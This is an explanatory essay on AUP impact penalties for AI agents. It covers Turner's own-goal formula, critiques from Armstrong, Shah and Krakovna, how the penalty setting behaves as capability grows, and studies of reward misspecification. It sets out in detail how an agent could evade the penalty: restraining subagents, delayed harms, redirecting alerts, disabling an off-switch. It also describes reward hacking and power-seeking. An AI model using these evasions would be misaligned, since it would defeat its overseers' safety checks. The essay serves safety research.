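Replying to *Appendix*, Turner said that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its real power, and he considered this the main problem left to solve. But he thought designers should be able to define an agent's own power cleanly. He compared the failure to the easy problem of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward because of how its designers set it up. Designers can change a bad setup without solving the much harder problem of specifying human values.

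The obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as the first agent's own, but this requires the designers to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that a subagent could be as simple as a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. Asking what the boulder could achieve if it tried makes little sense, yet a boulder and a programmed robot obey the same physical laws. *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* warns that any imperfect definition encourages the agent to build a subagent that falls outside it.

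Another suggestion was to add an auxiliary goal that changes whenever the agent creates a subagent. Armstrong replied in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this also requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. Even with a definition, the penalty for creating a subagent would have to be larger than the penalty the agent would incur without one.

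One commenter thought the loophole existed because AUP doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the designers removed the comparison with doing nothing, the agent might try to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter expected that a robust measure would need detailed knowledge of its environment and of who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. But his evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the SafeLife agents couldn't build other agents.

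Intent verification might stop the robot from building the subagent, because building it takes longer than walking straight to the blue button. But it would also stop the robot from taking the winding route, because leaving the direct route puts the button further away. If the direct route carried a heavy penalty, the robot would do nothing. This supports Armstrong's complaint that intent verification has trouble distinguishing an honest low-impact plan from an evasive one.

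Designers could also rely less on the penalty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes a version of AUP the fourth of five objectives in a strict order of priority, below deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, but above task reward. If the other objectives worked, a gap in the penalty would matter less, but they wouldn't make its measure of power more accurate. AUP's 2020 redesign also still has a version of the subagent problem.

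### How capable does the agent have to be?

An agent could avoid the penalty through delayed effects without planning to, or even knowing that it is causing harm. If a harm always arrives after the measured period, a learning agent receives no penalty for it, so nothing in its training discourages it. Ordering machines that will arrive after the cutoff, in order to gain an advantage later, takes more foresight, but probably much less than a person has.

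An agent could learn to redirect the alerts without understanding why this reduces a later penalty. If it practises the same job thousands of times, it could discover by accident that it scores better after redirecting them. A planner would instead have to predict how staff will react and how their reaction would change its penalty.

An agent might need very little intelligence to restrict itself. Any planner that can search a few steps ahead would find Armstrong's disabled move if it were available. Gridworlds don't usually include such a move, but real software often does. An agent could give up a password, delete one of its own tools or set a program to run after it has stopped. That program could serve as a subagent without being intelligent, just as the boulder could. So an agent with many available actions might find a simple version of the subagent loophole well before it could design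 another robot.

The full versions of observation tampering and the subagent plan are much harder to carry out. The agent has to know how it calculates the penalty, predict what it would do under each auxiliary goal, and keep all those values steady while something else gains power. Doing this for hundreds of varied goals probably requires planning at or above human level. The SafeLife experiments used only one auxiliary goal, so the agent has only one value to keep steady.

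## Does penalising gains in the agent's own goal hold up better?

Many of those loopholes exist because the penalty is based on a different goal from the one the agent pursues. In February 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP that removes this mismatch by penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own task goal. He designed this own-goal penalty with superhuman agents in mind, and assumed an agent that could instantly work out the best plan for any goal.

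The proposal depends on what Turner called the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that when an agent's goal doesn't match what people want, the best plans for that goal tend to end in catastrophe because they involve gaining power. If so, an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. An agent gains power to serve its own goal, which its designers already know because they wrote it. Turner thought they should penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve that goal enough that the gains aren't worth making.

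### Four changes to the formula

Turner started from a penalty with one auxiliary goal, divided by what the agent could achieve at that goal after waiting:

λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

Suppose the auxiliary goal is survival. A superintelligent agent could hide its gains in power with a machine like the false monitor, which would cut its chances of survival back to their old level if it ever pursued survival for its own sake. Turner's first change was to replace the auxiliary goal with the task goal, R. The machine wouldn't help the agent avoid this penalty, because anything that limits its ability to do its task also leaves it with less of what it wants.

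But a Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so this penalty charges the agent for doing its job. Turner therefore left immediate reward out. Write F(a) for how well the agent can expect to do at its task from the next step onwards, if it takes action a now. The penalty becomes

λ · |F(a) − F(∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Turner next changed the penalty's denominator so that the penalty would not fade as the agent grew more powerful. Turner thought an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. Dividing by the value of waiting gives a penalty of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the harmless gain and only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for the dangerous one. Turner instead divided by what the agent loses by waiting one step, V*(s) − Q(s, ∅). If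 that loss is zero, the agent waits.

Finally, he penalized only increases. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to do its task than the most ambitious plan would, and he didn't want to discourage caution. The full formula is

R(s, a) − λ · max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q(s, ∅))

To see what each change does, imagine an agent that runs a print shop and earns a point for every poster it delivers. If it waits, it earns nothing now and can expect 20 points from the next step onwards. Delivering a finished poster earns 1 point now and leaves the expected later points at 20. Using all the good paper on one big order earns 6 points now but lowers the later points to 15. Installing a second press earns nothing now but raises the later points to 30. The table gives the penalty for each action when γ is 0.9 and λ is 1.

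| Version of the penalty | Deliver a poster | Use up the paper | Install a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task goal replaces auxiliary goal | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Immediate reward left out | 0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Divided by the cost of waiting | 0 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Increases only | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

The final version penalizes only the second press, as Turner wanted. But it divides each gain by the best gain available at the time. In this shop, the second press gets the maximum penalty because no available option gives a larger gain. The penalty would be much smaller if the agent could also take over a chain of print shops.

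### What the inequality proves

The agent doesn't maximize R. It maximizes R minus a penalty, so Turner considered whether its ability to collect penalized reward could soar while its measured ability to do the task stayed flat. He ruled this out with a short inequality. For every state s,

V*_R(s) ≥ V*_AUP(s)

The left side is the most task reward the agent could collect from s, and the right side is the most it could collect once the penalty is subtracted. The penalty is never negative, so subtracting it can't increase the total. If designers keep the left side low, the right side is low too.

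The inequality sets an upper limit, and the agent may start well below it. If the agent could collect 10 points of task reward but only 2 of penalized reward, it could raise the second figure fivefold without changing the first. Turner acknowledged this in a footnote but didn't think it was a big problem. However, an agent that finds a way around the penalty gains exactly this difference. The inequality also doesn't show that the penalty will keep the left side low, or that people are safe when it is low.

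### The off-switch level again

Turner tested the new formula on the off-switch level. With the older penalty, the learning agent had disabled the switch whenever the penalty weight λ was at most 1. With the new penalty, it did so only when λ was at most 0.125, so a much smaller weight was enough to prevent this.

The new penalty subtracts about λ for each step the agent takes along the best route to the goal but, unlike the old penalty, nothing for reaching it. When λ is 0.125, about eight such steps cancel out a reward of 1, so the threshold probably depends more on the length of the route than on the presence of the switch. If the switch were removed and the route stayed the same length, the agent should still not take it once λ passed about 0.125.

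### A flat charge for the best plan

Shah worked out why the rate is the same for every step. Suppose the world is predictable and rewards depend only on the current state. The agent then gets the same immediate reward whether it acts or waits, so the cost of waiting is just the discounted difference in what comes afterwards:

V*(s) − Q(s, ∅) = γ · [F(best action) − F(∅)]

Dividing the gain by this cost always gives 1/γ, which is the 1.11 in the table. Every step of the best plan therefore incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whether or not the plan gains the agent any power.

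Shah's conclusion that the agent could never follow the best plan indefinitely is too strong, because it relies on adding up these penalties without discounting them, which gives an infinite total. If the agent discounts penalties as it discounts rewards, the total is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 5.6 when γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. A plan that earns 1 point per step is worth 10 before penalties, so it's still worthwhile. If the plan earns only half a point per step, it's worth 5, and the agent would do better to wait.

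His complaint still applies after the correction. Taking over every print shop in the country incurs no more penalty per step than keeping one press running, if each is the best plan available. The takeover also earns more reward to offset the penalty.

He then replaced the denominator with a constant, in a world where waiting changes nothing. The agent's objective is then equivalent to R(s) − k · V*(s), where the constant k rises with λ, so the agent is penalised for being in any state from which it could do well at its task. Shah thought this had more in common with satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough result, or with quantilization, where it picks at random from the better actions. He preferred both because they're simpler.

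Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher on relative reachability, objected strongly to Turner's conclusion that the agent's own goal was the best one to use. She endorsed Shah's concerns and expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximize its reward, depending on λ. As far as she could tell, Turner had tried the formula only on the off-switch level. She suggested a test with three possible outcomes: the agent only puts a strawberry on a plate, takes over the world while doing so, or does nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome, and she wanted evidence that the agent wouldn't switch between the other two as λ changed.

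The print shop is a counterexample to her prediction, since the agent can deliver finished posters forever without a penalty. But the agent avoids the penalty only when a single step earns the reward. Another commenter imagined an agent that can either repeat a small rewarding action or work towards a bigger reward. Suppose the small action earns 1 point each time, and a ten-step project earns 15 at the end. Ignoring discounting, the project incurs a penalty of about λ on each of its first nine steps, so it is worth 15 − 9λ, compared with 10 for repeating the small action. Once λ is above about 0.56, the agent gives up the project, even if the project involves only careful planning.

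Turner came to agree that the formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, and said this was one reason he wasn't satisfied with it. He had wanted something more like letting a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The walker could travel far but couldn't climb a mountain. His formula instead penalizes the walker for getting closer to the destination, even on flat ground.

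The formula can also be too lenient. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that leaving out immediate reward is safe only if it's safe for the agent to get as much reward as it can in one step. That may be true of a robot that moves one square at a time, but it is much less plausible for an agent that can launch a large program with a single command and collect the reward before the next step.

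### Is there a difference between using ability and gaining it?

Turner defended the idea behind the formula separately from the formula. He asked Shah to imagine a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him for expanding production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner thought this showed that "do the task without becoming more able to do it" was a natural instruction.

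Shah replied that the example works because the boss names the forbidden changes. He wasn't sure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or switch to a type of steel that causes fewer defects. He also couldn't see what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Almost every step in a long project improves the agent's position for the next one, which is why the formula has trouble with the ten-step project. Turner said these were good questions and that he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

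Shah had a more basic reason for preferring auxiliary goals. In a predictable world, an agent that follows the best plan for its task knows from the start how well it will do, so its expectations for that task never change. Its prospects for other goals do change, because it isn't following the best plan for any of them. Shah thought those changes made AUP a fairly good proxy for power, even though a very capable agent could game it. A penalty based only on the task goal loses most of that information, so the designer has to recover it by comparing the agent's plan with an artificial alternative such as waiting.

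### Harm without a gain in power

Krakovna also objected that the own-goal penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. The task goal leaves out the vase, which is why designers wanted a penalty, and a penalty based on the same goal leaves it out too. A random set of auxiliary goals might at least include one that depends on the vase. She also thought readers could easily assume that the SafeLife results supported the new formula, but those experiments used a different version of AUP.

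Turner agreed that the own-goal penalty would do badly in SafeLife, but he was mainly trying to stop the agent from taking power from people. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realize that breaking vases would get it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people kept power over it.

This reply applies only to harms that people can notice and respond to in time. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most life on Earth without making the AI any better at designing viruses. Turner's formula penalises the AI for reading biology textbooks, which improve its future work, but not for the escape. Removing the penalty on losses made this worse, because the formula wouldn't penalise the AI even if the pandemic destroyed its own laboratory. The older AUP would be more likely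 to penalise the escape, because a pandemic would probably change how well the AI could achieve many other goals.

She therefore doubted the catastrophic convergence conjecture itself. An accidental nuclear war could also be a catastrophe without anyone taking over the world. Turner's design depends on the conjecture more than the 2018 version did, because it measures only the agent's prospects at its task.

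### The subagent survives

Turner expected the own-goal penalty to rule out Armstrong's tricks, because an agent that built a subagent to limit its own ability to do the task would seem to defeat its own purpose.

Armstrong found a way round this, using a problem that a commenter named Ofer had raised first. Suppose the agent can build a powerful subagent in 10 turns. It programs the subagent with two rules:

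1. If the agent finishes on turn 10, the subagent restrains the agent and wastes turn 11, then starts maximizing task reward on turn 12.
2. If the agent finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts maximizing task reward on turn 12 without any delay.

On every turn spent building the subagent, the agent can expect the same task reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so F(a) equals F(∅) and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is ready, the agent does nothing forever, which also has a penalty of zero. The agent wastes one turn in the whole process.

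The scheme works because the penalty compares acting with waiting. Basing the penalty on the task goal stops the agent from separating what it wants from what the penalty measures, but the agent can still make waiting look as good as acting. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is that the agent can restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether another design would remove the incentive to do so.

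Turner didn't think the problem was fatal. Critics had often said that some flaw doomed AUP, and a design change had then fixed it. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. After five solved problems out of five, the chance of solving the next would be 6/7. But the rule assumes that the next problem is like the previous ones, and designers tend to solve the easy problems first. Turner granted that this problem had survived all his other changes, which he considered weak evidence that it was harder.

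### How Turner's view changed

Turner ended the series of posts that contained the new formula with probabilities for several of his claims. He gave 65% to the claim that some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for sub-human agents across an extremely wide class of real-world tasks. He gave only 25% to the claim that there is a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe, meaning a compact formula that an agent could safely maximize.

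This order of confidence is the reverse of his 2018 prediction. One figure is about side effects and the other about catastrophe, and neither is an estimate of how AUP would do at human level in particular. Still, if AUP became fully robust before human level and stayed that way, it would be the kind of simple solution he now gave a one-in-four chance.

He gave 70% to the catastrophic convergence conjecture and, assuming it was true, 85% to the claim that an agent penalized for gaining power, in the ordinary sense of the word, wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that limiting power would be enough. He thought it much less likely that anyone could capture power in a simple formula, which seems to be where the doubt came from. Even then, he wrote that he wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

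He also gave a 65% probability to the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own goal is better than penalizing gains in other goals. In a later discussion of the formula, he said that over the previous year he had come to think penalizing gains in the agent's own goal was worse than penalizing an average over many goals, which he thought gave the agent more sensible incentives. He still hoped there might be some good way to penalize an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal.

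In 2022, when Turner finished his doctorate, he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier, though he was still pleased with the SafeLife results. He said his new understanding of alignment hadn't given him specific objections to older approaches such as AUP, and he suspected he had been reluctant to admit how little hope he had for them. So his loss of enthusiasm is weaker evidence against AUP than the arguments about waiting and subagents.

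In October 2024, he returned to the example of the robot and the vase. He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on a language model would understand a request to clean a room and still break vases to finish faster. He could more easily imagine one that was "too dumb" to do the job properly and broke vases because it mispredicted the effects of its actions. AUP would offer little protection against such mistakes, since the penalty depends on the same predictions.

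## Can one penalty setting stay safe while the agent's abilities grow?

Even a penalty with no loopholes has to be set at the right strength. Too heavy a penalty stops the agent from doing anything, and too light a penalty barely changes its behavior. One setting can work at several levels of ability only if a given amount of measured impact means the same thing at each level.

### A unit of impact

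Even before an agent's abilities grow, the effect of a given λ depends on the arbitrary scales chosen for the auxiliary goals and task rewards. Suppose the auxiliary goals have scores between 0 and 1, and cleaning a floor changes each by 0.02. If the designers rescored the same goals out of 100, the change would be 2, and the same λ would penalize the agent a hundred times as heavily for cleaning the same floor. Turner and colleagues show that if designers multiply every task reward by some number, they must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour the same.

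Turner's answer in 2018 was to measure impact in paperclips. The designers build a machine that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent works out what its penalty for sending the signal would be. That figure is the impact unit, which was 0.5 in the paint example. The designers then choose a budget of N units:

value of a plan = task utility − (total penalty for its actions) / (N × impact unit)

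No task is worth more than 1, so the agent never chooses a plan that it expects to have more than N units of measured impact. If N is 30, it can have about as much measured impact as making 30 paperclips.

Turner added rules to stop the budget from growing. The agent could enlarge it by making paperclips more costly, so any action it expects to raise the unit is given a penalty of 1.01. The agent also keeps the smallest non-zero unit it has ever calculated and carries past penalties forward until the end of the operating period. If penalties didn't carry forward, an agent that expects a button to be worth 0.5, at a penalty of 0.1, would keep pressing it for as long as it was unlucky.

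### What happens when the agent gains resources

Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth one point for each unit of energy the agent has left. Making a paperclip uses 1 unit of energy, and a certain job uses 30.

| Agent's energy | Penalty for a paperclip | Penalty for the job | Job ÷ paperclip | Job ÷ total attainable after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.00003 |

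Measured in paperclips, the job uses 30 units of either agent's budget. Turner expected this to hold very widely, so that even an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would keep roughly the same budget. On the scale from the 2019 gridworlds, shown in the last column, a setting that lets the poorer agent use 30 units of energy lets the richer one use 30,000. Turner and colleagues let designers use either scale, but the paperclip scale looks much safer for an agent whose resources might grow.

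As an agent's abilities grow, it can do more with the same impact budget. Turner noted that a better-equipped agent might make several times as many paperclips because it would use its budget more efficiently. It could also do more harm, if that harm hardly changed its own ability to achieve goals.

Keeping the smallest unit causes problems when an agent loses resources. Goals in the 2018 version can't score above 1, so making a paperclip should have a smaller measured impact for a rich agent. Suppose that impact is 0.001 for a poor agent and 0.000001 for a rich one. An agent that becomes rich and then poor again keeps the smaller unit, so making one more paperclip counts as 1,000 units. With a budget of 30 units, it will do nothing for the rest of the period, which is a safe way to fail wherever inaction is safe.

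### An all-powerful agent

Turner also tried his measure on an extreme case called the Omni Test, in which the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. A good measure should still assign a high impact to every plan that would greatly influence the future.

Turner's agent passes by doing nothing. Because it can always put everything back as it was, making a paperclip doesn't reduce what it could achieve, so the impact unit is zero. For that case, Turner's special rule gives every action except waiting a penalty of 1.01.

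He called the result trivial and didn't think it was representative. It depends entirely on the special rule, since the measure itself gives zero both for making a paperclip and for rearranging the galaxy. An agent just short of omnipotence wouldn't trigger the rule. If making a paperclip lowered the agent's attainable utility by a trillionth, and dismantling a city lowered it by ten trillionths, the penalty for dismantling the city would be ten units. The agent could rebuild the city whenever a goal required it, so its own abilities would barely change, however much the residents lost. AUP uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's, and the proxy gets worse as the agent becomes able to replace whatever it destroys.

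### Relaxing the penalty slowly

Turner didn't claim to know the right budget, so he proposed starting with a small N, raising it slowly and stopping as soon as the agent was useful. An agent with bad aims would have only a small budget while people were finding out about it. But he admitted that nobody would know which new plans a larger budget allowed until they tried it, and he agreed with a critic that greedy people who wouldn't want to stop could abuse the procedure.

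Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had doubted that the same procedure was safe. Designers might reduce the penalty weight a million times while the AI did nothing, and the next reduction might make it dangerous without first making it useful. There might also be no weight that made the AI both useful and safe. News that the AI had done anything could spread and affect economic policy or the development of later AI, in which case the AI could only do nothing or have a large impact. The gridworld experiments found a usable range of weights, but those agents had very few plans to choose from.

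Turner returned to the problem, again writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, and proved how an agent's choice of plan changes as its designers relax the penalty. He compared two versions. With B for the impact allowance, they are:

- **Constrained:** choose the plan with the highest utility among those with impact no greater than B.
- **Scaled:** choose the plan with the highest value of utility − impact/B.

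The scaled version is the usual penalty with λ = 1/B, applied to a whole plan. The agent ignores impact when B is very large, but when B is close to zero it picks the plan with the least impact, which is normally to do nothing.

In the scaled version, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another once B exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should mow the lawn, even though the newspaper route averages $11.25 an hour, because the three extra hours bring in only $25, or $8.33 each. An agent with a rising allowance likewise starts with the gains that require little impact, and each further gain requires more. This tends to delay catastrophic plans, which is one reason Turner preferred the scaled version.

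### How a safe range can disappear

In an example with invented numbers, doing nothing has zero utility and zero impact. A reasonable plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1. A catastrophic plan has a utility of 1, as measured by the agent's faulty goal, and an impact of 10.

The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once B exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The catastrophic plan beats the reasonable one once B exceeds (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.6), or 22.5. Designers who start B at 1 and raise it in steps of 1 will get a useful plan at 2, far below the level where the catastrophic plan wins.

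Suppose a more capable agent finds a catastrophic plan with the same utility and a measured impact of only 1.5, perhaps by using a subagent. This plan beats doing nothing once B exceeds 1.5, before the reasonable plan is worth choosing. The agent therefore never picks the reasonable plan, and every allowance at which the weaker agent picked it now leads to catastrophe. Designers who started again from a low allowance and raised it would see the agent go straight from inaction to catastrophe, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

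Greater ability can also help. If the same agent finds a better way to do the job, with a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 1, the safe range returns, though narrower than the original.

| Best plans the agent can find | Safe range for B | Choice at B = 2 | Choice at B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (0.6, impact 1); catastrophic (1, impact 10) | 1.67 to 22.5 | reasonable | reasonable |
| Reasonable (0.6, impact 1); catastrophic (1, impact 1.5) | none | catastrophic | catastrophic |
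| Reasonable (0.9, impact 1); catastrophic (1, impact 1.5) | 1.11 to 5 | reasonable | catastrophic |

In examples like these, a safe range exists only if the reasonable plan has less impact per point of utility than the catastrophic one. A more capable agent may improve on both kinds of plan, and nothing in the formula makes the reasonable ones improve faster.

Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, preferred the constrained version. He argued that with subtraction, a plan to take over the universe could earn enough utility to outweigh any impact. Turner replied that utility can't go above 1, and that the scaled version works if catastrophic plans have enough additional impact. When they don't, a constraint can do better. In the table's middle row, a constrained agent would still choose the reasonable plan for any B from 1 up to 1.5. Designers would have to raise B in steps smaller than 0.5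 to be sure of trying a value in that range.

### Four numbers

TurnTrout's condition for how much additional impact is enough depends on four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. His example assumes that catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans and that the utilities of reasonable plans range from 0.4 to 0.7.

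Let the largest impact of a reasonable plan be 1. Any plan that isn't good enough has a utility below 0.4. The best reasonable plan adds more than 0.3 to that for at most 1 more impact, so it overtakes by the time B reaches 1/0.3, or 3.33. A catastrophic plan adds at most 0.6 to the utility of any reasonable plan, and at least 9 to its impact, so it can't overtake before B reaches 9/0.6, or 15. The catastrophic threshold is therefore at least 4.5 times the reasonable one. (Turner calls this "4.5-buffering", but by his own definition, which subtracts 1 from the ratio, it is 3.5.)

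If designers start below the safe range and never more than quadruple the allowance, they can't skip past that range. But the condition doesn't tell them where to start. Turner imagines a team that has proved its buffer is large enough and plans to begin with B = 1. Because the buffer is only a ratio, that proof doesn't show that 1 is safe. He suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising the allowance by the same amount each time.

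Turner expected estimates of the four numbers to be informal, but still better than a feeling that the penalty was probably severe enough. Three of the numbers describe plans that designers want and can examine. The fourth, the smallest catastrophic impact, has to cover plans that nobody has thought of, and it is the most likely to change as the agent improves. The proof assumes a fixed list of plans. Better search adds plans to the list, which can lower the minimum but not raise it. A better world model may raise it, as when the agent in the corridor learned that its key opened every room.

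The condition describes what a good impact measure would achieve, but it doesn't show that AUP achieves it. A successful test of one agent shows only that the allowance was too small for any catastrophic plan that agent could find. The same allowance may be safe for a more capable agent, but only if that agent's catastrophic plans still have much more measured impact than its reasonable ones.

### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

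Designers could instead keep changing the weight after the agent starts work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes the criticism that AUP has no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety. Its own method keeps AUP's comparison with a safe default action, but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. After each action, it updates the weight:

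new λ = old λ + η · (harm − target)

Harm is a number between 0 and 1, the target is the average harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight λ rises when harm is above the target and falls when harm is below it. The paper proves that average harm can't stay above the target in the long run if the default is harmless and a high enough λ always makes the agent choose it. In 100-step runs of a text adventure game, violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty.

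This suits an agent whose abilities keep changing, because nobody has to guess the new weight. But the weight rises only after the agent does harm. The weight is sure to be high enough once it reaches the largest utility gain from any action divided by the smallest penalty on any harmful action. In the illustration above, that is 1/10, or 0.1, for the weaker agent and 1/1.5, or 0.67, for the stronger one. If an agent found a harmful plan with a penalty of 0.01, the weight might have to reach 100. Starting from zero with η at 0.1, that would take at least 1,000 harmful actions.

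The penalty weight also falls while the agent acts harmlessly, so an agent that became more capable during such a period would face a lighter penalty at the end of it. With a target of 5%, 19 harmless actions cancel the increase from one fully harmful action. According to the paper, the method controls the long-run rate of harm and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### When the agent foresees too much

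The opposite failure is a penalty so strict that a capable agent does nothing, as with the agent that could foresee its own effects on the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein treat such unavoidable effects as the fundamental difficulty with low impact. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter changes the result by choosing a different candidate, partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. They don't think this should count as a high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

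Some of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures compare the probability of an event with and without the AI's involvement. For example, an AI might serve breakfast to a voter. If it can't predict the election, its estimate of each candidate's chance stays the same whatever it serves, so the breakfast has no measured impact. If it knew the voter and the other votes well enough, changing the breakfast could move a candidate's chance from 0 to 1, the largest impact possible. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations make their approach easier for this reason.

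AUP avoids some of this because it counts only effects on what the agent could achieve, but the paperclip unit doesn't remove the rest. Turner calculated the unit from the paperclip's immediate effects, while the penalty for a plan also covers long-term effects, including the small shifts in the chance of shutdown that worried Shah. Turner acknowledged that the unit leaves out this noise. Suppose the unit is 0.001, N is 30, and the agent foresees that each email it sends will shift the chance of shutdown by half a percentage point. Each email adds about 5 units of penalty, so six emails use up the budget. An agent that didn't foresee the shifts could keep sending them.

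If an agent does nothing, its designers will want to raise the allowance, which can be dangerous. In the original illustration, the two plans had impacts of 1 and 10. Suppose the agent now foresees 15 units of trivial effects from any action, which raises the impacts to 16 and 25. The reasonable plan isn't worth choosing until B reaches 26.7, but the catastrophic plan beats doing nothing once B reaches 25. The safe range has disappeared, even though the agent has found no new plans.

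Armstrong and Levinstein thought it more promising to exempt the effects that people want. In one of their examples, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and each supplies one of the two coordinates. Each AI's penalty covers only the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. In fact both AIs are running, so the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can discover that they are both running, because their behaviour then becomes undefined. It would presumably be harder to prevent more capable AIs from discovering this.

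## What do today's AI systems show about capability and side effects?

The arguments so far are about an agent that estimates its own penalty, subtracts it from the task reward and picks the plan with the best total. Today's AI agents don't choose actions this way. Most are language models trained to use tools such as email, web browsers and code editors, and they needn't contain anything like this formula.

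### What training changes

A trained agent is a policy, a rule stored in a neural network that chooses the next action based on what the agent has seen. During training, software scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the network to make actions that lead to high scores more likely. After training, the agent acts on whatever habits and aims it has picked up. This is the background to Turner's later warning that a reward function doesn't specify an agent's goals.

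Suppose developers train an agent in thousands of simulated corridors and penalize it for taking a master key. The agent could learn to avoid access it doesn't need. But if every master key in the simulator is large and brass, it could instead learn only to avoid large brass keys. Both habits would earn the same score in training, but only the first would stop the agent from accepting an administrator's password it didn't need.

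So a trained agent may foresee a gain in power without avoiding it. But researchers can still test two ideas from the debate in agents trained without an impact penalty. One is Turner's premise that more capable agents foresee more of their side effects. The other is his critics' worry that more capable agents find more ways to score well on a flawed objective. Most of the evidence is indirect in this way. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished models. None of the studies below trained a model with AUP.

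### Stronger agents, same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave an aim too little weight, while others measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one.

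In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true aim is short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stop on the ramp and never merge. This raises the average speed because most of the cars are already on the highway, but it leaves the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

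| What the experimenters increased | Where | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | All four environments | Fell for five of the nine flawed rewards |
| Amount of training | Riverraid | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Fell |
| Accuracy of what the agent observed | Covid | Fell slightly |

In four of the five cases where larger networks did worse, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues warn that nobody could have predicted these changes by extrapolating from smaller agents. This is a problem for designers who test a penalty on a weak agent and keep the same setting for a stronger one. But with the other four of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did not do worse. When the experimenters rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving and for not shooting, larger networks flew better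 and scored more points in the game.

The Covid result shows that better knowledge may not make up for a flawed reward. The reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. More testing gave the agent more accurate information about the epidemic, but it did slightly worse on the true reward because its objective didn't count this harm. An AUP penalty would count harm only if it changed the agent's own abilities.

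Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models, whose objective is often a network too. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote n answers and a small reward model picked its favourite. The true score, from the large reward model, followed the curve

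true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the picking has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. By d = 4, which takes about 24 million, it is back to where it started.

More search eventually lowered the true score, but a bigger language model didn't make this worse. When the model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same d and fell short of the predicted score by almost the same amount. Larger reward models, however, gave better true scores. That supports the advice from Lindner and colleagues to make the penalty as sophisticated as the agent, though the comparison covers only two sizes of language model.

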